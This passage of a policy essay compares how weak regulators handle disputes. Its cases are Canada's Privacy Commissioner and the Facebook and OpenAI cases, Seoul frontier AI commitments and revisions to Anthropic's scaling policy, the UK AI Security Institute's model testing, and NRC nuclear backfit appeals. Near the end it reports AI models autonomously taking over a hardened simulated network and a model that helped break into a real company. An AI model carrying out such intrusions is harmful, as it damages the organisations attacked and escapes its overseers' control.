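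When a company refuses to follow the Commissioner's recommendations, the Commissioner can apply to the Federal Court, which can order the company to correct its practices and pay damages. The judge hears the matter afresh, and the Commissioner has to prove that the company broke the law. A company that disagrees with the Commissioner's reading of PIPEDA can therefore carry on and wait for a lawsuit. In the EU, the company would have to sue, and it would usually have to comply in the meantime.

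### The personality quiz

The longest test of this arrangement concerns Facebook, now Meta. In November 2013 Aleksandr Kogan, then a professor at the University of Cambridge, launched a personality quiz on the platform. Facebook let apps request data about users and their friends, so the roughly 272 Canadians who installed the quiz exposed the data of more than 600,000. Kogan sold data from the quiz to Cambridge Analytica, which used it to target political messages before the 2016 US presidential election.

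The Federal Court of Appeal's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada v. Facebook, Inc* (2024) describes a warning that Facebook missed. In 2014 Kogan asked for more data, and Facebook refused because the quiz did not need it. But it was giving existing apps a year to adapt to stricter rules, and it let the quiz keep collecting friends' data without investigating how Kogan used it. Facebook removed the quiz in 2015 and asked Cambridge Analytica to delete the data, but did not tell the people affected.

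The Commissioner opened an investigation in 2018 and reported in April 2019 that Facebook had neither obtained valid consent nor protected its users' data. Facebook disputed the findings and refused to carry out the recommendations, according to the law firm Deeth Williams Wall's *Facebook breached Canada's privacy laws says Federal Court of Appeal*. The Commissioner went to court in February 2020.

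### Two readings of "meaningful consent"

Under PIPEDA, consent is valid only if it is reasonable to expect that the person would understand the "nature, purpose and consequences" of what they are agreeing to. Facebook said it met this standard because everyone who joined had accepted its Terms of Service and Data Policy and could use its settings to limit what apps received. The Commissioner answered that most people never read those documents. The friends of people who installed an app had no chance to see that app's privacy policy.

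In *Privacy Commissioner of Canada v. Facebook, Inc* (2023), Justice Michael Manson of the Federal Court dismissed the case and complained of an "evidentiary vacuum". The Commissioner had not used the power to compel evidence from Facebook, had called no expert to explain what Facebook could have done differently, and had offered no testimony from users about what they expected. Manson accepted that such evidence was not strictly necessary, but he thought he could only speculate about what users understood without it. He also thought it would be unprincipled to interpret the law more expansively for a social media giant when it applies equally to a car dealership.

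The Federal Court of Appeal unanimously reversed the lower court in September 2024. Justice Donald Rennie held that the test is what a reasonable person would have understood, and that judges define that person themselves, so testimony from individual users has no role and the Commissioner did not need an expert. Rennie found enough evidence in Facebook's own documents and admissions. The two policies totalled about 13,600 words, and Mark Zuckerberg had told the US Senate that most people probably did not read them in full. Facebook had checked only that the link to each app's privacy policy worked, not what the policy said.

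On this reading, the friends had agreed to "an unknown disclosure, to an unknown app", for a purpose they could not know. Rennie reached the same conclusion about the people who installed the quiz, because nobody would think that taking a personality test gave a stranger permission to sell their data to a political consultancy. Facebook argued that it could not have read millions of privacy policies, and Rennie replied that it had created that problem itself by inviting the apps onto its platform.

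Rennie's approach to evidence would help a regulator less in a dispute over frontier AI. He contrasted consent, which a judge can assess from everyday experience, with medical standards and safe product design, where "a judge is neither a practicing doctor nor a licensed engineer". Deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold is much closer to the engineering cases. To win, a regulator with the Commissioner's powers would need to gather expert evidence and the developer's internal test results before going to court.

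Neither court gave the Commissioner's interpretation any special weight. The Court of Appeal repeated its earlier holding that judges owe the Commissioner's report no deference, because the case is about the company's conduct, not the report. The Commissioner won on appeal because the three judges' own reading of the law was much the same as the Commissioner's.

### The letter of 2010

Facebook also argued that the Commissioner had already approved its practices. After an investigation in 2008 and 2009, the Commissioner had recommended that Facebook stop giving apps the data of users' friends, but dropped that recommendation when Facebook proposed a screen on which each user would approve an app's requests. In September 2010 the Commissioner wrote that Facebook had met its commitments, and encouraged it to keep improving its oversight of developers.

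Canadian law has two defenses for someone misled by an official, and Facebook raised both. Rennie rejected them, finding that the letter was ambiguous and that the technology had changed a lot since 2010. He said that because the court hears these cases afresh, Facebook should have worried about complying with the Act, whatever the Commissioner thought of its practices in 2010. He also held that an old letter could not stop a Commissioner from carrying out a statutory duty today.

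His account of the letter is somewhat inconsistent, because a few paragraphs earlier he called the Commissioner's language "broad and unqualified" and urged officials to avoid categorical statements. If they follow that advice, companies will get vaguer answers. The ruling also makes any answer less useful, since a company that follows the Commissioner's view can still lose in court. EU companies that rely on the Commission's guidelines are better protected, at least against fines.

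### Seven years without a final reading

| Date | Event | Time since the finding |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | The Commissioner finds that Facebook broke the law | |
| February 2020 | The Commissioner applies to the Federal Court | 10 months |
| April 2023 | The Federal Court dismisses the case | 4 years |
| September 2024 | The Federal Court of Appeal finds a breach | Over 5 years |
| December 2024 | The Court of Appeal suspends its own order | Over 5½ years |
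| June 2025 | The Supreme Court of Canada agrees to hear Facebook's appeal | Over 6 years |
| March 2026 | The Supreme Court hears the case and reserves judgment | Nearly 7 years |

The later dates come from the Supreme Court of Canada's online case record, *Facebook Inc. v. Privacy Commissioner of Canada*. Mondaq's *Privacy goes to the top court* identifies the two questions before the judges: what meaningful consent requires, and how far a company must monitor the third parties it gives data to. By early December 2026, more than seven and a half years after the finding, the Court had not announced a ruling. The Court of Appeal's judgment should still guide lower courts in other cases, but Facebook has never been under a binding order in this case.

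A loss might not change much for Facebook. The Commissioner had asked for an order requiring clearer consent and continuous monitoring of apps, under the court's supervision. The Court of Appeal declared only that Facebook had broken the law between 2013 and 2015. Facebook said it had since stopped apps from requesting friends' data and tightened its reviews, and the judges did not have the evidence to decide whether an order would still serve a purpose. They gave the two sides 90 days to try to agree on an order.

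In *Canadian privacy commissioner eyes fines, consent changes in Facebook case*, Swift (2026) interviewed the current Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, about his next steps if Facebook loses. He seems unlikely to obtain a fine, because PIPEDA's remedies for this kind of breach are corrective orders and damages.

### The OpenAI investigation

The ChatGPT investigation began on 4 April 2023 and ended on 6 May 2026, according to the Ontario Bar Association's *AI innovation meets privacy regulation*. The federal Commissioner ran it jointly with the privacy regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta, provinces that have their own privacy laws for businesses. It covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both of which OpenAI had retired by the time the regulators reported.

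The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) concludes that developing ChatGPT was a legitimate purpose, but that OpenAI collected far too much personal information from the public internet, including from social media and discussion forums where people mention their health or their children. It also reports that OpenAI released the models without a finished policy on how long to keep the data and without testing how accurate ChatGPT was about individuals.

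The main legal dispute was over consent. OpenAI argued that people had implicitly consented to its use of their public posts and some of what they typed into ChatGPT. The federal, British Columbia and Alberta regulators said OpenAI needed express consent, because some of the information was sensitive and hardly anyone in 2022 expected a company to train a chatbot on it. Quebec's regulator concluded that OpenAI had not documented how it informed people or, where necessary, obtained their consent.

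OpenAI "generally disagreed" and maintained that it had complied in most respects, but it cooperated. During the investigation, it introduced a filter that masks names, phone numbers and other personal details in training data, and set rules on how long it keeps data. It then promised to notify people who use ChatGPT without an account that it may train on their chats, and to provide data in a clearer format to people who request their own. It also agreed to test a safeguard that stops its models from revealing the names and birth dates of public figures' young relatives. It must send the regulators quarterly reports until it has met every commitment.

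The four regulators disagreed about whether this was enough.

| Regulator | Can it order a company to comply? | Conclusion on consent |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Commissioner | No | Breach, conditionally resolved by OpenAI's commitments |
| British Columbia | Yes | Breach, and OpenAI cannot obtain the consent the law requires |
| Alberta | Yes | Breach, and OpenAI cannot obtain the consent the law requires |
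| Quebec | Yes, and it can impose fines | Breach, unresolved |

The British Columbia and Alberta regulators explained that their statutes were more specific and left them less room for a "pragmatic and flexible" reading. In their view, ChatGPT is still built on data that OpenAI had no right to collect. Although both can give orders, neither ordered OpenAI to do anything about a product that millions of Canadians rely on. They joined the other two regulators in making recommendations and monitoring OpenAI's progress.

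The federal Commissioner's reason for closing the consent issue deserves some suspicion. He noted that people now know more about how companies train language models, so their reasonable expectations have changed. That is probably true, but it means that a practice nobody expected in 2022 became easier to justify while the regulators were investigating it. A developer that disputes a rule based on reasonable expectations therefore gains from delay, even if it never persuades anyone about the law. For Facebook, the passage of time had the opposite effect, because Rennie held that a company must do more as people come to understand the risks.

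If OpenAI breaks its promises, the Commissioner will have to go to the Federal Court, normally within a year of his report. He would still have to argue over the meaning of consent, a point OpenAI has never conceded, and the Supreme Court may have changed the test by then.

### Attempts to add order-making power

The Canadian government has twice proposed to strengthen the Commissioner. A 2020 bill died when Parliament was dissolved for the 2021 election. Its successor, Bill C-27, would have created a Consumer Privacy Protection Act under which the Commissioner could order companies to comply and recommend fines to a new tribunal. That tribunal would also have heard companies' appeals and decided questions of law for itself. A 2023 commentary on the Facebook case, published by Mondaq, raised the question of whether the new system would lighten the Commissioner's burden of proof. The bill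 died in January 2025, when the government ended the parliamentary session.

Dufresne renewed the case for reform, saying in his office's announcement that the OpenAI findings highlighted "the need to modernize Canada’s privacy laws". Under a system like the one in Bill C-27, the Commissioner still wouldn't have had the last word on the law, but a company that disputed an order would have had to start the case itself, and obey the order unless it was suspended.

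There is some evidence that the power to give orders brings disputes, including the regulators' own mistakes, before a judge sooner. In 2021 the same four regulators told Clearview AI, an American company that had built a facial recognition tool from billions of photographs copied from the internet, to stop collecting Canadians' images. Clearview refused. The three provincial regulators issued orders that December, but the federal Commissioner could not. Clearview challenged the orders, and courts in British Columbia and Alberta had ruled by May 2025, less than four and a half years after the joint findings. The Alberta judge also decided that part of the province's consent rule violated freedom of expression.

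### Speed, candor and cheap cooperation

Defenders of regulators without strong remedies argue that such bodies can publish their views quickly because they need not prepare every case as if for a trial. They also argue that companies tell more to a regulator that cannot fine them, and that most companies will fix a problem voluntarily if that costs less than a dispute. The same reasoning supports bodies with even less formal power, such as the UK AI Security Institute.

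The Commissioner's record on speed is mixed. Dufresne opened an investigation in January 2026 into sexualized deepfakes made with xAI's Grok chatbot and announced in June that they had violated privacy law, according to *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (Karadeglija, 2026). Five months is fast, and a published finding can influence other companies even if it binds no one. But the OpenAI investigation took 37 months, longer than either model it examined stayed in service.

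OpenAI was fairly candid, giving the regulators extensive written answers and letting them interview employees. The Facebook case shows the drawback of relying on goodwill. Facebook told the courts that it had taken about six million enforcement actions against apps but did not explain what they were for, and Manson faulted the Commissioner for not compelling more evidence. Because the court hears the case afresh, a regulator that relies on cooperation may arrive with too little proof. If it compels documents from the start in case it has to sue, it loses much of the informality meant to encourage candor, though a company that expects a lawsuit has reason to be guarded anyway.

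The argument for cooperation that demands little of a company is the strongest of the three. On 3 December 2026 the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) published a letter in which Meta agreed to "reasonable efforts" to improve how people recover hacked or disabled accounts. In return, Dufresne suspended his investigation. If he decides that Meta has fallen short, he must give it notice and 30 days to respond before he can resume. The threat of a resumed investigation is mild, but improving account recovery does not threaten Meta's business, and the arrangement may well get results sooner than a court would.

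Cooperation is much less likely when the company thinks the regulator has misread the law and complying would be expensive. Google refused to remove certain search results about a complainant, so in August 2026 Dufresne asked the Federal Court to order their removal, according to Global News' *Privacy watchdog takes Google to court over ‘right to be forgotten’ case*. The office had anticipated the dispute and in 2018 asked the court to decide first whether PIPEDA applied to Google's search engine. The Federal Court of Appeal confirmed in 2023 that it did. Asking early settled one question of law before the Commissioner made any finding, but it took five years and left the rest of the dispute open.

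It is also unclear how much of OpenAI's cooperation was due to the federal Commissioner. OpenAI was dealing at the same time with three provincial regulators that could issue orders and with European authorities, including the Garante, which had fined it. The filter and the retention rules may have been responses to all these regulators.

Stronger remedies would have cost Facebook far more. In 2019, the year the Canadian Commissioner issued recommendations, the US Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion and imposed a detailed privacy program. AFP's *Judge orders Meta to pay $25 bn to New Mexico* (2026) also mentions a later $18 billion settlement with 48 other states, covering claims that included some linked to Cambridge Analytica. But Facebook settled with the Federal Trade Commission without admitting wrongdoing, so that case produced no court ruling on what the law required.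 Canada's slower and weaker process may still produce such a ruling from the country's highest court, on conduct that ended in 2015.

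## Voluntary commitments and bodies that cannot enforce them

Canada's Privacy Commissioner cannot order a company to change, but he can take it to court. Usually nobody can take a frontier developer to court just for breaking a voluntary promise. A prosecutor may argue that the promise misled the public, as California's Attorney General does in his suit against OpenAI, but no official is responsible for interpreting such a promise while the company is still acting on it.

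### What the companies promised in Seoul

Britain and South Korea hosted a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 AI companies, including Google and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. More companies joined later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The UK government announced that signatories without a published safety framework were to produce one before the next summit, in France.

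The companies promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks, unless adequately reduced, "would be deemed intolerable". They committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. They also promised to publicly report their models' capabilities and limitations, and to explain "how, if at all", outsiders such as governments took part in assessing the risks.

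The commitments name nobody to interpret these promises. Each company defines its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and decides for itself whether a model has reached them. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, so Google's is the US government, even though its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is based in London. The commitments require a company to assess a model's risks before deploying it, but they do not define deployment or set a deadline for publishing the results.

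### Google's "experimental" release

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, its equivalent of a system card. In April Fortune (2025) reported that critics thought this broke both the Seoul commitments and Google's earlier pledge to the White House. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said that the release was "experimental" and that Google had already run safety tests. She said the company would collect feedback from a limited release and publish the model card when the model was ready for production.

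The release was not very limited. TIME reports that days before Doshi spoke, Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, saying it wanted to get the model to more people as soon as possible.

Google published a short model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes an AI governance expert who called the card "meager" and "worrisome". On 28 April Google added a 17-page document, which reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. It mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, claims in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* that Google's later technical reports did not name them either.

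In July a member of the British Parliament asked the government to assess whether Google had complied. The minister, Feryal Clark, replied that signatories should "stand by their agreements" and that the UK AI Security Institute was discussing safety frameworks with the major developers (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025). Clark did not clearly say whether Google had complied, and her answer would not have bound the company if she had.

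On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter that PauseAI published. They asked the company to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model. PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63 signatories. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models undergo checks "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers", according to Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025).

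The text of the commitments gives Google a reasonable defense on timing. It requires risk assessment before deployment, which Google says it did, and sets no date for publication. Even PauseAI describes the late report as a violation of the "spirit" of the promise on risk assessment. But calling the model "experimental" adds little to that defense. A model's potential for misuse depends on who can use it and what it can do, so a label the company chooses should not decide whether the public learns about the risks.

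The critics have a better argument about outside testing, since the phrase "third-party external testers" hardly explains how outsiders were involved. Google named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis only when TIME asked in August. It also said then that it had shared the model with the UK institute only after the March release, although readers of its general statement about checks during the "development process" could easily have assumed that the institute had access before release. The commitments did not clearly require earlier access, but without the letter and the press coverage, the public might not have learned when the institute received the model.

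Other companies that had promised to report also did so late or not at all. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model", since the company's reasoning models outperformed it on many benchmarks. OpenAI had some basis for this reading, because the Seoul commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. It also published the report on its Deep Research tool 22 days late. By late August 2025 xAI had published nothing on Grok 4, which it had released in July. PauseAI's British director told TIME that the group had singled out Google because of its London base.

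SB 53 has since settled the timing in California by requiring transparency reports by the day of release. But under the act, sharing a model with outsiders for the "primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it does not count as deployment. A company that released an "experimental" model to collect feedback could try to claim that exclusion, although a court would probably be skeptical if millions of people could use the model.

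### Anthropic's promise to pause

The Seoul commitments left the details to each company's own framework, and Anthropic already had one. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to stop scaling up its models or delay releasing them whenever it could not meet the safety requirements, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), for their level of ability. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, Anthropic called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable feature. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that promise with one that depends mostly on what competitors do.

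| Version | When Anthropic would pause or delay | What competitors could change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Whenever its ability to scale outran its ability to meet the required safeguards | It could loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as reckless scaling by a rogue state, after consulting governments |
| 2.2, May 2025 | When a model in training matched or exceeded one that needed stronger security, until that security was in place | It might lower the required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection |
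| 3.0, February 2026 | When it had a clear lead with a "highly capable" model, or when every competitor with such a model had strong safety measures and Anthropic's were weaker | Outside those two cases, it made no promise to delay |

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. It also promises a roadmap of safety goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. In some cases, an outside reviewer must assess the report publicly. The policy defines a "highly capable" model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

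Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. For example, its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Governments had moved slowly, and the company might be unable to provide some of the strongest safeguards without their help. It also argued that if it paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace.

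*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis by Williams and Freund, also describes the old policy as a commitment to pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and he asks why any other company should make such a commitment if Anthropic cannot. The critics have a point, because a promise to pause matters most when competitors are moving ahead and pausing is expensive. But some outside readers had warned well before 2026 that the policy did not strictly require a pause, while others remembered Anthropic's employees telling them that it did.

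### Updating a promise or escaping it

In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said that its framework had always meant something narrower than its critics thought. Anthropic instead announced that it was changing its own policy. The difference matters for accountability because, after an open revision, outsiders can still judge the company's earlier conduct by the old text. A company that claims the old text never meant what people thought also changes the standard for its past conduct.

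An openly announced revision can still be a way to avoid an obligation, so its timing matters. Anthropic said it was acting before it reached the levels where a pause might become necessary, and the public record broadly supports this. But on 10 February it had written that it was becoming harder to rule out that its newest model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing that threshold would have required a written case that the risks were under control, but probably not a pause, because Anthropic had already activated the security standard the threshold called for. Anthropic therefore rewrote its obligations before it had reached them, but while it was getting closer to them.

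The timing of some earlier revisions looks worse. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its tests for ASL-4 before it trained any model that needed ASL-3 safeguards. It dropped that promise in March 2025, two months before it first activated those safeguards. On 14 May 2025 it also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) argues, plausibly, that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick that gets around a model's safeguards) than through theft by an employee. But outsiders had good reason to be suspicious when the company relaxed a standard just before it had to meet it.

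A revision is also easier to justify if the company has learned something new. Anthropic could not have known in 2023 how inconclusive its biology tests would be, so those results are a fairly strong reason for version 3.0. Competition is a weaker reason, because Anthropic had already considered it. A footnote to the 2023 policy said that the fact that other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to," and that Anthropic wanted to avoid a race to the bottom. By May 2025 it had made an exception for competitors that raced ahead, and in 2026 it built the policy around them. The company may be right that pausing alone would make the world less safe, but it knew about that problem when it made the original promise, so version 3.0, though an honest revision in form, is partly a retreat under competitive pressure.

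Anthropic made a smaller change in April 2026 that handled an ambiguity well. Readers had pointed out that its threshold of doubling the rate of progress could mean progress in AI capabilities as a whole or in researchers' productivity. The company chose capabilities and published the correction in version 3.1. This choice probably makes the threshold harder to reach, since faster researchers still need computing power, but Anthropic settled the matter publicly before any known dispute over a particular model.

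Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation". The 2025 policy had a more specific rule: when the text was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic followed the officer's or the chief executive's judgment and tried to clarify the text in the next update. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request an outside review of a risk report and approve the choice of reviewer. A third party checks once a year whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

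These arrangements give outsiders more information but no power to overrule Anthropic's interpretation of its commitments. The company decides, for example, whether it has "clear evidence" that it leads its competitors, and it admits that it will often lack enough information to tell. It recommends that third parties eventually decide which developers must justify the safety of their models and whether those developers' arguments are adequate.

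Anthropic said in 2025 that its policy helped satisfy the Seoul commitments. Version 3.0 of the policy is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model if its risks stay above the company's thresholds, because that promise has no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic could answer that each signatory defines its own thresholds and can take competitors into account when doing so, but nobody has the authority to decide whether that answer is good enough.

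### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government set up the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 as a research organization, and it has become one of the main outside testers of frontier models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers tests of more than 30 systems over two years, in fields including cyberattacks, chemistry and biology. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no statutory power over developers, so it cannot demand access to a model, delay a release or order a company to change a risk rating.

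Developers therefore decide which models the institute can test before release, and on what terms. Once a model is public, the institute can use it like any other customer, but the model's safeguards make its dangerous abilities hard to measure. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around the safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of disallowed requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A tester who wants to know what Astra could do without those safeguards needs OpenAI to remove them. As developers get better at blocking misuse, outside testers will depend more on their cooperation.

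During the 2024 election campaign, Peter Kyle, who became the minister responsible for AI after the vote, said he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans to regulate AI, partly to stay closer to the Trump administration. The institute still has no power comparable to the European Commission's power to demand access to a model.

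On 1 December 2026 AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both models had taken over its hardest simulated company network. Both succeeded without human help in every completed run, and both carried out original security research. The network's builders had hardened it and had not deliberately left a way in. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. Progress had been fast. In April AISI had announced that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish an easier network, which required a 32-step attack that would take people about 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

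The institute concluded that the new result supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. Before Astra's release, OpenAI had said only that it "cannot rule out" that level, so the result gave the rating positive evidence from outside the company. The result best supports the part of OpenAI's definition that covers new attacks on well-defended targets. It is weaker evidence for the other part, which requires the model to find flaws in many real critical systems, because the institute tested a single simulated network. The network had no active defenders, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start.

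GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that attacked Hugging Face in July, never solved the same network. That gives OpenAI some support for having rated Sol only High, but not much, because Sol had already helped break into a real company. The test doesn't settle how to rate the unreleased model that attacked alongside Sol.

California's Attorney General or the European Commission could cite the institute's findings as technical evidence in a dispute with OpenAI. A judge would probably take them seriously, since the institute has tested many models and does not sell one. But the findings would not settle what "hardened" or "all severity levels" means in OpenAI's framework, and OpenAI could bring its own experts to challenge the test.

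The institute's lack of power would matter most if it disagreed with a developer. Suppose OpenAI had rated Astra High, and the institute had concluded from the same test that it was Critical. The institute could publish its conclusion and brief ministers, and the publicity might persuade OpenAI to reconsider. But OpenAI could point to the missing defenders and the extra access, keep its rating, and give the institute less access to its next model.

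## How nuclear and car safety regulators handle technical disputes

If the UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI disagreed about what a test showed, nobody would have to resolve the disagreement. Older safety regulators have procedures for this. In the United States, a power company can appeal within the Nuclear Regulatory Commission when its staff change their reading of a safety rule. Exelon did so in 2015 and 2016 to defend its Byron and Braidwood plants in Illinois. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a carmaker to recall vehicles, but has to prove its case in court if the carmaker refuses. Tesla avoided a court case in 2023 by recalling about two million cars over its Autopilot software, while stating that it disagreed with NHTSA.

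### The backfit rule

A nuclear plant can run for more than half a century, and engineers' views of what is safe change in that time. Owners could not plan if the NRC applied every new view to plants it had already licensed, but old plants might become dangerous if it never did. The backfit rule is a compromise. The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, introduced it in 1970, and the NRC rewrote it in 1985. A backfit is a change to an approved plant, or to its design or procedures, that the NRC requires because of a new regulation or a new staff interpretation of an old one. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that NRC managers and technical staff had disagreed over what counted as a backfit until the 1985 rule defined it.

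The NRC's older guidelines recognize three grounds for a backfit.

| Ground | What NRC staff must show | Cost-benefit analysis? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety improvement | The change substantially increases safety, enough to justify its cost | Yes |
| Adequate protection | The public would not be adequately protected without the change | No |
| Compliance | The plant breaks an existing rule or a written commitment by its owner | No |

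The compliance exception is easy to abuse, because staff can describe almost any new interpretation as enforcement of the old rule. The Commission, the agency's governing body, tried to prevent this in 1985 by explaining that the exception was for plants that had failed to meet "known and established standards" because of an "omission or mistake of fact". "New or modified interpretations" of what counts as compliance would need a full analysis.

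### The safety valves

The four reactors at Byron and Braidwood keep their cooling water liquid by holding it at high pressure. A tank called the pressurizer, which contains water with steam above it, controls that pressure. If the pressure gets too high, safety valves at the top of the tank open, release steam and close again.

Emergency cooling pumps occasionally start when there is no emergency. They could then add so much water that the pressurizer fills and the safety valves release water instead of steam. A valve built for steam might stick open as a result, turning a minor fault into a continuing leak of cooling water. The plants' own safety documents do not allow this, because a minor fault must not by itself cause a more serious one.

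A stuck valve contributed to the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, later tested valves of that type. NRC staff relied partly on those tests in 2001, when they accepted Exelon's analysis as part of approving an increase in the reactors' power. They approved a related change in 2004. During a later review, other staff began to doubt the evidence.

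On 9 October 2015 the NRC told Exelon that the plants did not comply. Its staff now assumed that a valve not qualified for water would stick fully open, and noted that Exelon had no water-qualification documents under the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) code. They acknowledged that this was a change of position and therefore a backfit, but relied on the compliance exception and did no cost-benefit analysis.

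### Exelon's two appeals

Exelon first had to appeal to the director of the office that had imposed the backfit. An internal NRC email gives a timetable of about eight weeks for such appeals, but this one took 21 weeks. A three-member panel heard Exelon at a public meeting in March 2016, and the director rejected the appeal in May. He held that the established standard was the ban on minor faults becoming serious ones. In his view, the earlier reviewers had made a mistake of fact by treating the valves as qualified for water.

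Exelon's *Appeal of Imposition of Backfit Regarding Compliance with 10 CFR § 50.34(b)* (2016) took the dispute to Victor McCree, the NRC's most senior staff official. Exelon agreed that minor faults must not escalate. It said the disagreement was over how to show that a valve would close, and that no established standard required ASME certification for this purpose. The two documents staff cited were only guidance and dated from 2005 and 2007, after the approvals. Exelon also argued that the 2001 reviewers had known exactly what evidence they were accepting, and that if the NRC could call an approval a mistake of fact just because later staff would have decided differently, the exception would leave the rule with little effect.

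McCree appointed a new panel, which reviewed decades of documents and interviewed people who had worked on the earlier approvals. The NRC released a working draft of the panel's report, which explains its reasoning in detail. The panel agreed with the staff that the ban on escalation was an established standard, but found that the standard did not specify how to qualify a valve. In 2001, if well-informed engineering judgment showed that a valve was unlikely enough to fail, reviewers could assume it would close. The demand for ASME certification first appeared in the 2015 backfit.

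The panel also rejected the claim that the 2001 reviewers had made a mistake. The reviewers had consulted the agency's leading expert on these valves, and the panel found no sign that anyone had believed the valves were certified for water. Later staff disagreed with the reviewers' judgment. *Nuclear Energy Institute Comments on September 13, 2016 Public Meeting* (Pietrangelo, 2016) quotes the final report as excluding cases where staff had "changed its mind" about a requirement's wording or about how much assurance it calls for. The panel also wrote that the backfit rule in effect puts the burden of proof on the staff. Pietrangelo, whose institute lobbies for the nuclear industry and had backed Exelon, complained that the company had needed two appeals to get an analysis this thorough.

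The panel also asked how much the valves mattered. The NRC's research office estimated that even a perfect fix would reduce the annual risk of core damage by at most 1.5 in 10 million. The panel cautioned that core damage risk was not the only measure of safety, since the ban on escalation is meant to provide a margin against surprises. But the estimate suggests that staff would have struggled to justify the cost of the backfit.

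McCree granted the appeal on 15 September 2016, 11 months after the backfit. NRC's *Response to Exelon Appeal of Backfit Imposed on Braidwood and Byron Stations* (2016) lists the documents the agency released with the decision, including a 61-page panel report and a 48-page risk study. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2016) told its clients that McCree had repeatedly acknowledged the staff's technical concerns but decided only whether the exception applied. Other plant owners could therefore use the decision's test in disputes unrelated to valves.

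### A sound ruling on doubtful evidence

A year later NRC staff re-examined the 1980s valve tests and concluded that it was "inappropriate" to cite them as proof that the valves would close after passing water. Miranda (2020), in *Comment on FR Doc # 2020-06081*, argues that this removed the basis for McCree's decision. Samuel Miranda, a retired NRC engineer, drafted the 2015 backfit and so was defending his own work, but he quotes the staff's words and dates each step. He says the correction applied to every plant except Exelon's. He points out that five reactors elsewhere had dealt with the same problem years earlier by upgrading a different set of valves, which he thinks was faster and cheaper than appealing.

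McCree's ruling can be right even if the valves are unreliable. The staff had to show that the earlier approval rested on a factual mistake, and a later reinterpretation of the same test data is closer to a change of mind. Miranda's argument is an objection to the rule itself, which lets an owner rely on an approval even when the approval was wrong. But the staff could still have imposed the change by showing that the public needed it for adequate protection.

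His criticism of the procedure is harder to answer. According to NRC visitor logs, Exelon's lawyers and executives visited the agency 14 times during the first appeal and seven times during the second. The logs do not include what they discussed, and NRC policy treats such visits as general conversation. But McCree's panel held no public meeting, because Exelon and the Nuclear Energy Institute declined one and the panel did not offer one to anyone else. People living near the plants had no right to appeal. They could petition the agency to act against an owner, but the NRC's inspector general found that none of the 38 petitions filed from 2013 to 2016 had led to an order.

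### What the NRC changed

In June 2016, a week after Exelon's second appeal, McCree asked a committee of senior managers to review how the agency handled backfits. The committee reported a year later that the existing rules and guidance were generally clear and effective. The agency then revised its internal policy and in 2020 published draft guidance for staff, which Miranda quotes at length.

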